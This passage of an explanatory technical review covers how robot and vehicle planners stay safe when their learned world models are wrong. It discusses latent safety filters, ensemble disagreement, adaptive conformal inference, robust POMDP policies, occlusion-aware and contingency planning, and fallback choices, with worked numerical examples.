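- The encoder combines the previous latent state, the last action and the new camera image into a new latent state, a short list of numbers that stands for the present situation.
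- The transition model predicts the next latent state from the present one and the chosen action, before the next image arrives.
- The decoders turn a latent state back into an image and a predicted reward.

One version uses 230 numbers to represent a 64-by-64-pixel image and whatever the network has retained from earlier images. Training raises the probability that the decoders assign to the recorded images and rewards. It also lowers the KL divergence between two distributions over the same latent state, one from the encoder, which receives the new image, and one from the transition model, which doesn't.

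After training, the transition model can run on its own output for many steps without new images. Researchers call this imagination. Dreamer learns its policy from imagined sequences because they are much easier to produce than real ones.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used imagination to build a safety filter, later known as LatentSafe. They first train a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative when the latent state z shows a visible failure, such as sweets on the table. They then learn a safety value V, which satisfies

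V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

where z′ is the latent state that the transition model predicts after action a. The value is the worst classifier score still to come if the robot does its best to stay safe. It can be negative before anything has gone wrong, for example when the robot has jerked the bag up so fast that a spill is unavoidable. If the planned action leads to a predicted state with too low a value, a learned safe policy takes over.

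The filter learns both the value and the safe policy from trajectories simulated by the world model, so Nakamura and colleagues claim only that it avoids failure within the robot's representation of the world.

### What disagreement can and can't reveal

The usual warning signal for a learned model is ensemble disagreement. Engineers train several networks on the same recordings, starting each from different random weights. The networks make nearly the same prediction when the recordings contain many similar situations, but their predictions spread apart when there are few, because each network extrapolates differently.

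Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built this signal into a filter called UNISafe. Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next latent state. The disagreement score is the entropy of the pooled predictions minus the average entropy of the separate ones, using a form of entropy that is quick to compute. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ, and whose averages differ by d, the score works out as

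ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−d²/4σ²))

The score is 0 if the averages are equal, 0.12 if they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.67 if they are four apart, close to the maximum of 0.69. Two networks that both predict widely scattered outcomes around the same average also score 0, so the score separates a lack of data from randomness the networks predict.

UNISafe counts any transition with a score above a threshold as a failure, so the safety value steers the robot away from situations that the recordings don't cover. Without such a rule, the model can predict safe outcomes for unsafe actions. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the recordings never showed a car entering a forbidden area. When the imagined car drove into it, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three, the robot failed 41 percent of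 the time with no filter, 30 percent with LatentSafe and 20 percent with UNISafe.

But networks that learn from the same recordings all miss whatever the recordings leave out. Each network's error has a part common to all of them and a part of its own, and the spread between their predictions depends only on the second part. Suppose five flat-road models all learn from the car that braked only on a long climb. All five would underestimate the stopping distance on the descent by about 17 metres, so their predictions would almost agree.

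*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about automated risk decisions, where a second model trained on the same biased data fails along with the first. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that a prediction can be biased even when their score classifies the situation as familiar.

### Imagination that drifts back to the familiar

Berger and colleagues found a further problem when a model imagines many steps ahead. They trained Dreamer-type models on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They used five random seeds per task and gave each model a five-member ensemble. From each run, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest ensemble disagreement and the ten with the highest, and had the model imagine ten 50-step trajectories from each. They then ran the same actions in the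 simulator and compared the imagined body positions with the true ones.

Over long imagined sequences that began from familiar states, disagreement stayed low and steady while the error in the body positions grew. When the sequences began from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high and quickly fell to the same low level, even though the error kept growing.

Their explanation is that the transition model pulls imagined sequences back towards situations that were common in training, where the five networks agree even though the real body is in a different situation. Two-dimensional plots of the latent states show this pull in all four tasks, though Berger and colleagues describe the plots as observations rather than definitive findings. For comparison, they examined an ensemble that predicts a similar cheetah's joint positions and speeds directly, without images. From an unfamiliar start,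 its predictions became unstable and its disagreement was high, correctly signalling that the predictions were unreliable.

Berger and colleagues also found that the imagined rewards were systematically too high when compared with the simulator's rewards for the same actions, starting from 1,000 random states in each run. They suggest that the familiar situations were mostly ones in which the trained policy was doing well. A safety value learned in imagination could develop a similar bias if most of the recordings were safe. Both errors were much smaller when new images kept correcting the latent state, so the danger is greatest for whatever the system learns or plans from long imagined sequences. Nakamura and colleagues limited their imagined sequences to 25 steps to reduce drift.

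Other measurements of how closely disagreement tracks error vary widely. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) calculated the rank correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For five predictors that shared one image encoder and modelled a simulated cheetah, the correlation was 0.68 when the actions came from a trained policy and 0.03 when they were random. Disagreement was thus informative near the training data but almost useless away from it, where the warning matters most. Two other types of world model, tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar actions, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.42.

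*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduced a world model for robots and obtained a more favourable result. Among predictions equally far into the future, the correlation between disagreement and error was at least 0.58, although the size of the disagreement did not match the size of the error. Disagreement can therefore help rank predictions even when a fixed threshold on it is unreliable.

### The car in the slippery zone

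Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed that shared error can make a safety filter fail. They trained a Dreamer-type model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved one and a half times as fast as in training. In the run they describe, the car entered the zone on its way towards an obstacle, and all three existing filters they tested failed to prevent a crash.

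Unlike LatentSafe, UNISafe had a means of adapting, but when the car sped up, UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed and stayed below the threshold until the collision. Cao and Bansal mapped the score across positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone. The ensemble's score missed the change because it depends on the latent state and the action, which both looked familiar, and does not use the outcome, which was the only thing that had changed.

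The third filter, ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), does use what happens next to check a learned critic. The critic estimates the safety value of taking an action in the present state. One step later, ACoFi recalculates that value from the new latent state. If the first estimate was too optimistic, ACoFi requires a higher value before allowing further actions.

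In the slippery zone, the recalculated value was at least as high as the first estimate for several steps, so ACoFi detected no error. Because the critic had learned both values from the same model of a slower car, their agreement showed only that the critic was consistent, not that its values were accurate for that road.

Huriot and colleagues' own results have a related weakness. In a simulated driving task, ACoFi reduced unsafe steps from 140 to 20 per 1,000, compared with a fixed threshold. But a step counted as unsafe when the learned value was negative, so the evaluation relied on the same critic as the method.

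Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures how far the world model's prediction was from the latent state that the encoder infers once the new image arrives:

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

Here ẑₜ is the predicted latent state and zₜ the inferred one. The formula gives a prediction error like the innovation in a Kalman filter, but doesn't divide it by the model's predicted variance. The safety filter uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction. It then searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value, and evaluates the planned action against that worst case.

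Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, the worst direction lowers the value by 0.2 per unit of distance, and the safe policy takes over when the worst-case value falls to 0.15. A radius of 1 gives a worst case of 0.3, so the action goes ahead, but a radius of 2 gives 0.1, so the safe policy takes over. In the slippery zone, the latent error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

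### How the errors set the radius

To turn errors into a radius, Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for predictions about a world that keeps changing. The designer picks a target α for how often the true value may fall outside the predicted set. The method keeps a working level αₜ and sets the radius so that a fraction 1 − αₜ of past errors fall within it. After each step it updates the level:

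αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

The miss term is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ is the step size. Cao and Bansal use a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. A miss lowers the level by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, for example from 0.2 to 0.16, and the next radius then covers 84 percent of past errors instead of 80. Each update without a miss raises the level by 0.01. Four such updates cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at one in five.

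After five misses in a row, the level reaches 0 and the rule makes the set unlimited. A robot that considered every possible latent state would almost always find a disastrous one and never act, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius, using errors on separate calibration recordings to choose the cap. The filter also starts at the cap, because with these settings the rule can't give a finite radius from fewer than four recorded errors.

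Gibbs and Candès prove a limit on the miss rate that holds for any sequence of data. The level stays between −0.05 and 1.05, because an unlimited set never misses and an empty one always does. It starts at 0.2, so it can move by at most 0.85. Every miss above or below the target number shifts the level by 0.05, so after T steps the number of misses is within 0.85/0.05 = 17 of the target, and the miss rate is within 17/T of 0.2. After 100 steps, which take less than seven seconds on a robot that acts 15 times a second, the bound allows a miss rate 17 percentage points above the target.

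The same argument gives a tighter limit on the dangerous side. Too many misses push the level down, and it can fall only from 0.2 to −0.05, so there can be at most five excess misses. This limit applies to the uncapped radius. With the cap, Cao and Bansal's theorem adds an allowance for errors larger than the cap, and it holds only with a stated probability. The long-run miss rate is at most 30 percent with at least 95 percent probability for their simulated robot arm, and at most 45 percent with at least 75 percent probability for their real arm.

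The theorem also assumes that the new run is interchangeable with the calibration recordings. An unexpected slippery zone would violate that assumption, and Cao and Bansal point out that the filter's own interventions can too.

A larger step size makes the filter react faster but makes its radius less steady. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 and a target of 0.1 for daily predictions of stock-market volatility, which makes the bound 181/T. This bound is acceptable over many years of trading but gives no guarantee for a robot's first 100 steps.

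The guarantee concerns the average rate of prediction misses, not collisions. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The permitted misses can come close together, perhaps just as the robot reaches an obstacle. Even when there is no miss and the true latent state is inside the search radius, its safety value may be much too high because it comes from the same faulty world model.

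### A vase, a tomato and 480 runs

Cao and Bansal next tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 recordings, of which 1,286 ended in failure. With only the model's natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods'. When they introduced larger errors by changing the time step or delaying the images, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

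UNISafe had the fewest failures in these altered conditions, but it often left the task unfinished. Its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold, so the safe policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. This kind of signal was too sensitive near the vase, although it was too weak in the slippery zone. Cao and Bansal suggest that the networks disagreed more often here because the task involves more complicated images and contacts than the car task does.

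Their own filter also left more runs unfinished under these conditions. It could pull the arm back to safety, but the task policy had not learned to resume from there.

In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal recorded 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions: normal throws, throws with a sudden jerk, and otherwise normal throws with the images delayed by ten steps (two thirds of a second). They replayed each recording with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs. A filter counted as rescuing a failed throw if it intervened in time to keep the tomato from landing outside the bin.

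Under normal conditions, all the filters rescued many of the throws that would have failed. When the arm jerked, LatentSafe and ACoFi rescued few, while UNISafe and the error-based filter still rescued many. With delayed images, the best of the older filters rescued only half as many throws as the error-based one. Cao and Bansal suggest that delayed images still resemble the ensemble's training data, even though they no longer match what the arm is doing.

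Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics processor, compared with 17 to 18 for the others. The arm acts 15 times a second, so each step can take up to 67 milliseconds. These results favour measuring the error directly, but each condition included only 20 failed throws. The replayed actions also did not respond to the filter, so UNISafe could not stall as it had in the simulation.

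Harmless randomness also raises latent error, a drawback that ensemble disagreement was designed to avoid. In one run, the error spiked when the tomato bounced around in the dustpan before the throw began. The filter is also reactive, since the error can rise only after the car enters the slippery zone.

### When the encoder has no feature for the cause

Latent error compares two latent states, so it can reveal a hidden cause only if that cause changes something the encoder represents. Even then, the size of the error may have little to do with safety. Vakalis found that three models of a running cheetah predicted changes in the latent state that pointed in nearly the right direction overall. But the part of the predicted change that encoded the cheetah's speed was almost unrelated to the real change and about twice as large as it should have been. A measure that weights all parts of the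 latent state equally could easily miss such an error.

Two other studies found that the raw signal was weak. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) tested whether the size of the prediction error could distinguish slightly altered dynamics from normal ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.44 and 0.60 for the weakest changes. A score that measured the error only along the directions in which such changes should move it did better. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) found that surprise at single new transitions was too weak and noisy for a reliable alarm. It monitored the KL term in the world model's training loss instead.

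The problem is worse when the encoder leaves out the dangerous object. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared scenes where a ball moved the same way but a block stood in different places, so the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. In the latent space of an ordinary planner, almost every safe case lay in the same small region as a dangerous one. A latent space trained to predict safety kept the block's position. At the same rate of missed hazards, a filter using this space refused about half as many safe actions as one using the planner's.

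Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the model keeps such features. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the system needs to know to act safely. The KL term in Dreamer's training can make this worse, because it penalises the encoder for information that the transition model can't predict.

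Images may also contain no sign of a hidden cause. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials when its filter was trained on both colour and thermal images, but failed to lift it in 85 percent of trials when the filter was trained on colour images alone.

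Cao and Bansal did not test their method on a task like this, but it probably would not have helped much. If neither the prediction nor the encoder represents temperature, the two can agree closely while the wax overheats. The robot with the offset distance sensor likewise detected nothing unusual before it hit the wall.

Kim and colleagues look for such gaps before deployment by training a simple classifier to predict the safety label from the encoder's output, then estimating how much of the uncertainty about safety the image removes. For the wax, colour images removed about 22 percent and thermal images 80 percent. Accuracy was misleading because the classifier was right 87 percent of the time with colour images alone, mainly since most examples were safe. But the check needs labels that show when the wax was too hot, so someone must already know that temperature matters.

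They also trained a world model that received only colour images but had to predict the thermal images too. With that model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the encoder's output contained no more information about the current temperature than before. The robot had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but it still could not detect when to lift it. It intervened earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

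Choosing the right variables can matter more than giving a world model a sophisticated structure. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested a world model with explicit causal links in small artificial systems. The paper scored safety violations from 0, for a planner that knew the true system, to 1, for a planner that ignored the effects of its actions. The causal model scored 0.25 when it used the system's true variables and 0.68 when it had to learn its own latent variables. The best conventional model scored 0.31.

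In Kim and colleagues' second task, a robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. The contents become visible only when rice spills onto the plate. The encoder can then detect the spill and the latent error may rise, but the failure has already happened. The world model with only a colour camera predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one.

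Kim and colleagues compensated by requiring the camera-only robot to stop at a predicted risk of 2 percent, compared with 24 percent for the robot that also had a touch sensor. Each robot then spilt rice in 14 percent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the robot with the touch sensor went ahead in 60 percent of trials and the camera-only robot in only 18 percent.

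## How can a planner stay safe when no model it holds may be right?

The robot that could not feel whether its bottle was full became as safe as the better-equipped robot only by refusing most of the harmless pours. Any planner with an incomplete model similarly has to give up some harmless actions to be safe, and a short calculation shows what this tradeoff depends on.

Suppose a robot can either pass a person or wait. Waiting has a loss of 1, and passing has no loss if the robot's model is right. But if a cause missing from the model is at work, passing has a 10 percent chance of an accident with a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss is 100. If the robot assigns probability r to such a cause being at work, its overall expected loss from passing is 100r, so it should wait whenever r is above 1 percent.

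The probability reserved for the case where no model is right has to come from outside the robot's belief, like the probability ξ that Halpern and colleagues give to inexplicable events. In the room with two doors, that belief reaches odds of a million to one. A planner that treats the remaining one in a million as its only doubt calculates an expected loss of 0.0001 from passing, so it passes.

Experience can put an upper bound on r, but a tight bound takes many observations. If the robot passes 300 people and no unmodelled cause turns up, its designers can be 95 percent confident that r is below 1 percent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With a loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.01 percent and they need about 30,000 such passes. The bound also holds only if someone checks each pass for causes the robot cannot detect, and it applies to the next room only if that room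 resembles the earlier ones.

An intermediate action with a small loss makes the exact value of r matter less. If passing slowly incurs a loss of 0.3 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 1 percent, it is the best choice for any r between about 0.3 percent and 7 percent.

### Planning for the worst model on a list

A designer who can't name the right model may be able to list several candidates. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, define a hidden-model POMDP as a set of POMDPs with the same actions and observations, one of which is the true one. If J(π, Mᵢ) is the expected reward of policy π when model Mᵢ is true, the aim is to find

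π* = argmax_π minᵢ J(π, Mᵢ)

This is the policy whose worst result across the set is as good as possible. It needs no probabilities for the models.

In their small example, an agent has to cross a grid without hitting an obstacle, which may be in any of three places. The agent can't observe its position, only whether the obstacle is in its current row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A policy optimised for one obstacle location averages at least one hit in at least one of the other two. With the robust policy, the agent remembers enough of its observations to work out where the obstacle is, and the worst result is equivalent to a 2 percent chance of one hit.

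The method alternates between finding the model in which the current policy does worst and adjusting the policy to do better in that model. To avoid checking every model separately, it groups models that predict the same result for an action. Galesloot and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks with between 81 and about 131,000 models, allowing an hour of computing per run and averaging over ten runs.

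On the largest benchmark, the best older approach reached 64 percent of the new method's worst-case score. When the new method optimised a policy for only ten of the 131,000 models, that policy reached 91 percent of the same score, so planning for a few bad cases gave some protection against others like them. Results on the smaller benchmarks were mixed. With 1,600 models, optimising for a random ten gave a worst-case score 23 percent better than optimising for all of them, so optimising for the full set is not always worth the computing time.

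All this assumes that the true model is on the list. Suppose the robot in the room with two doors can pass the person on either side, with a penalty of 4 for a bump and 1 for waiting, as before. Its list has only the models for door A and door B. The best worst-case policy is to watch for a while, then pass on the side away from the person's apparent destination, which gives a penalty of about 0.8 in both models. With the pacing person, this policy repeats the earlier mistake of passing on the right, and the actual penalty is 1.6.

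Adding a third model, in which left and right steps are equally likely, prevents this mistake but makes the robot always wait. Under that model, waiting has a loss of 1 and passing has a loss of 2, so the lowest possible worst-case loss is 1, and only a policy that never passes achieves it. The robot would wait even for someone who had taken 50 steps in a row towards door A, because doing better under the other two models can't reduce the worst-case loss.

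Some robust methods are even more cautious because they allow the worst-case model to change at every step. Galesloot and colleagues fix the model at the start, so the policy can learn from what it observes.

### How wrong can the sensor model be?

Tolerance analysis measures how large an error a finished policy can withstand. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, look for the largest δ such that the policy loses no more than a chosen amount, even if every observation probability is off by up to δ in the most harmful way. A larger δ allows every error that a smaller one does, so the worst case never improves as δ grows. The search can therefore test the middle of the range, discard one half and repeat.

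The allowed δ varies widely between problems. In Tiger, a standard test problem, an agent listens at two doors, one of which hides a tiger, before it opens one. What it hears is right 85 percent of the time. Limiting the loss to 5 percent of the policy's value allows a δ of only 0.0031, so the accuracy can fall no lower than about 84.7 percent. In RockSample, where a rover checks rocks from a distance and collects the good ones, the same limit allows a δ of 0.14, and even the worst possible sensor would reduce the policy's value by only 35 percent.

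In one case study, a rover chooses between a sandy corridor, where it may get stuck, and a longer route that is always passable. It first measures the sand's texture and grain size with unreliable instruments. Accepting a 20 percent loss allows a δ of 0.2. In the worst case within that limit, the rover takes the long route more often when the sand is passable, which does little harm, and gets stuck more often when it isn't.

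Another case study compares two policies for inspecting manufactured parts, one designed for a machine that is 99 percent accurate and the other for a machine that is about 90 percent accurate. Both let through about one faulty part in 100, but the policy designed for the worse machine tolerates much more inaccuracy. Two policies can thus look equally good under their own models and differ greatly in how well they tolerate errors in those models.

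In a third example, a policy for cancer testing uses a test that misses 20 percent of early cancers. Tests are infrequent and the disease is rare, which limits the harm a bad test can do. If the designers accept a loss of about 48 quality-adjusted life years out of 98.5, the policy stays within that limit however large the test's error is.

Kraske and colleagues also analyse errors that depend on what has happened so far. This version gives a more cautious answer and is much faster to compute, though a problem with 16,385 states still took about half an hour. It can represent the glare that made the door camera's second report repeat its first, but the glare raises the chance of a false "open" after an earlier one from 0.2 to 1, which is far more than a tolerance of 0.2 would cover.

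The analysis takes the rest of the model as given, assuming that the world moves as the model predicts and that the model gives a nonzero probability to every observation that can occur. The tolerance is also useful only if a designer knows roughly how large the real sensor error is.

### Everything that physics allows

A planner can avoid listing intentions altogether by keeping clear of every place another road user could reach in time. Theunisse (2024), in *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*, a master's thesis from Delft, applies this idea to vehicles that may be hidden from view. The planner starts by assuming that there could be a vehicle anywhere it can't see. At each update it does two things:

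1. It expands the hidden region by the farthest a vehicle could have driven since the last update.
2. It removes whatever the robot can now see is empty.

Some places stay out of view but drop out of the region where a hidden vehicle could be, because no vehicle could have reached them without being seen. The robot may enter only places that this region will not reach.

The guarantee depends on the assumed speed limit. If that limit varies with an object's class, as the predicted goals did in Uber's software, the region for an object classed as static never grows. The planner also needs correct figures for its own robot. Theunisse measured a small wheeled robot's errors in sensing distances, estimating its position and following a path, and added margins to cover them. Most of the margins on the robot's path were one standard deviation, which leaves about one error in six uncovered. Theunisse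 argues that the public should debate and decide how much error to cover, rather than leaving the decision to engineers.

These margins made it harder for the robot to cross a model intersection. With other small robots as traffic, the planner needed a gap of 4.7 metres between vehicles, compared with 2.7 metres without the margins. Theunisse then placed a parked vehicle beside the robot's lane, in five different set-ups. Without margins, the robot crossed in all seven attempts in each set-up. With them, it failed every time in four of the five, because it could not establish that the lane behind the parked vehicle was clear until it had driven past. Removing only the margins on what the robot could see restored every crossing, but because the sensor errors are real, the safe way to achieve this is with better sensing.

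Even for the version with margins, Theunisse had to make the favourable assumption that there were no other vehicles in the robot's starting lane. The calculation doesn't include drivers reacting to what is in front of them, so a vehicle following the robot could in theory drive straight through the robot's position, and no path would then be free of collisions.

The same problem arises on full-size roads. The car in the braking example takes about 4 seconds to stop from 20 m/s (45 mph) on a flat road, and a person running at 3 m/s covers 12 metres in that time. A car that had to be able to stop for anyone who might run out could not drive at that speed past a pavement with people on it. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

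### Keeping a safe branch open

Much of this caution comes from looking for one path that is safe whatever happens. Suppose an oncoming driver may either give way or turn across a self-driving car's path. A single plan that is safe in both cases has to brake now. A contingency plan has a short first part that suits both cases and then divides into one branch for each. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, choose the plan that minimises

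J_shared + Σ p(λ) × J_branch(λ)

where J_shared is the cost of the first part, λ is an intention of the other driver and p(λ) is its probability. The car carries out only the beginning of the plan before it replans.

The safe branch is available only for a limited time. The car in the braking example needs 41 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If its plan divides after 1.2 seconds, the time Mustafa and colleagues use in their overtaking scenario, it travels another 24 metres first, so it has to start the plan at least 65 metres from where it might have to stop. If it had learned its friction estimate on the long climb, it would calculate 58 metres and lose the safe branch without detecting the loss.

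Contingency planning also assumes that the car will have identified the other driver's intention by the time the plan branches. Mustafa and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong branch can cause a collision, and that the probabilities from prediction software are often poor. Their planner therefore updates p(λ) by Bayes' rule as it observes the other driver. This helps the planner choose between the listed intentions, but not when the true one is missing. In the room with two doors, the robot would treat the ambiguity as resolved and discard the branch it needed.

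The shared part of the plan may also protect less than it seems to. Mustafa and colleagues limit its risk, defined as the chance of a collision multiplied by the collision's severity. That chance is a weighted average over the predicted intentions, so an intention with a very small weight hardly restricts the plan.

### Paying to look again

When the planner is unsure, another observation may be worth more than a cautious path. An ordinary POMDP planner values an observation only if it is likely to improve a later decision. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, add a direct reward for reducing uncertainty, so that the value of a check becomes

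−(its cost) + expected information gain + expected value of what follows

The information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief, computed with natural logarithms. Active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, fixes the weight on information gain at 1, so designers don't have to tune it.

Cooper and Velasquez tested a planner that overrates its sensors' accuracy by 0.10, for example by treating an 80 percent accurate test as 90 percent accurate. They used two very small problems: Tiger, which has two possible states, and Diagnosis, which has four possible conditions and two tests. The table shows the share of 2,500 runs that ended in the right choice.

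| Problem and sensor model | Planner that values information | Planner that values only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger, correct | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Tiger, overrated | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Diagnosis, correct | 97.4% | 89.0% |
| Diagnosis, overrated | 89.0% | 87.9% |

Cooper and Velasquez's figures give little support to their conclusion that the drive to gather information partly compensates for overconfidence by keeping the planner checking. In Diagnosis, an advantage of 8.4 percentage points shrank to 1.1, a difference small enough that chance could produce it in 2,500 runs. Overrating the tests by just 0.05 brought the information-seeking planner down to 88.8 percent, while underrating them by the same amount did no harm.

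In the Tiger problem, the planners probably stopped listening too soon. With the correct model, the best policy is to listen until one door leads by three reports, which identifies the right door 99.5 percent of the time. A planner that assumes its hearing is 95 percent accurate stops at a lead of two, which identifies the right door 97.0 percent of the time at the real accuracy. Both planners ended up close to 97.0 percent, so valuing information does not seem to have led to waiting for a lead of three.

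The general reason is that an observation can't, on average, remove more uncertainty than the belief contains. After the 50 steps in the room with two doors, the robot's belief contains about 0.000014 units of entropy, so the bonus for looking again is at most that large. It could not justify a check that carried even a thousandth of the penalty for waiting. The bonus encourages a planner to reduce the uncertainty in its belief, but a misspecified model can leave almost none to reduce.

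### Stopping is a decision too

When a planner runs out of acceptable paths, it needs a fallback, usually stopping or pulling over. The calculation at the start assumed that waiting was always safe. Suppose instead that waiting carries a 5 percent chance of the same accident when an unmodelled cause is present. The expected loss from waiting is then 1 + 50r, so waiting is better than passing only when r is above 2 percent, rather than 1 percent. If waiting is as dangerous as passing in those situations, no reserve can justify waiting.

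A fallback therefore has to suit the situation, which the system must identify correctly. Pulling over was the wrong response in San Francisco because the software didn't recognise that a person was under the car. Theunisse's planner counts a stop as safe only outside the intersection, so it needs accurate estimates of where the intersection begins and where the robot will stop. The versions without error margins overran the intersection boundary by an average of 17 centimetres, on lanes half a metre wide.

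In fail-safe planning, the vehicle follows an efficient path based on what others will probably do, but only while it has an emergency manoeuvre ready that works against everything they could do. Mustafa and colleagues point out that this protects the vehicle only as far ahead as the manoeuvre extends, and does not guarantee that another will be available afterwards. When their own planner finds no path within its risk limit, it takes the least risky one that the car can physically follow. That is reasonable when every option is bad, but the planner ranks the paths using the same predictions that may have led the vehicle into that situation.

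### Deciding in time

A safeguard is only useful on the road if the vehicle can compute it in time. The number of cases in a contingency plan multiplies with each extra road user. If each driver has three possible intentions, two other drivers give nine combinations and five give 243. The robust policies of Galesloot and colleagues took up to an hour to compute, and Kraske and colleagues intend their analysis for use before deployment. Both methods leave little computation for the vehicle, but neither can respond to something the designers left out.

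Theunisse's planner ran on the robot and replanned three times a second. It tried speed profiles one at a time, kept the fastest safe one so far and returned it when time ran out. Every path it accepted ended in a safe stop, so the robot could fall back on continuing along an accepted path. Slow computation adds caution because the robot must allow for how far hidden vehicles could have moved since its last scan. For traffic at 20 m/s, a delay of a third of a second adds nearly 7 metres to that allowance.

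The system also needs a rule for when to switch to its fallback and when to switch back. Low model confidence β or a large prediction error can trigger extra caution, so that the system is more cautious only when the model is predicting badly. Switching back can be harder, as it was for the simulated arm that retreated from the vase and then could not resume its task. A robot stalled on a road can block an ambulance or tempt other drivers into risky overtaking. A test that counts only collisions may still rate the robot as safe, so any assessment of waiting should include these consequences.

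### Worst cases and probabilities

Planners that limit the probability of a collision can move through traffic that would stop a worst-case planner, but they depend on the model to calculate that probability. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that four standard methods of planning on a belief all assume that somebody supplies the model, or at least a simulator of it. Worst-case planners don't need the probabilities, but they protect only against the possibilities in their set, and each addition can make them slower or stop them altogether.

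Fail-safe planning sensibly combines the two, using probabilities to choose where to go and worst cases to check that there is a way out. It works best when the worst case is brief and keeping a way out has little effect on performance. Undetected ice is harder to handle, because the car in the braking example would have to drive at about 9 m/s (20 mph) instead of 20 m/s to be sure of stopping on it within the usual 41 metres. A planner that always kept undetected ice in its set would drive at that speed even in July, and every journey on such a road would take more than twice as long. Relying on a weather forecast would let the planner drive normally for most of the year, but if the forecast missed a frost, the car would be going too fast to stop within 41 metres on ice.
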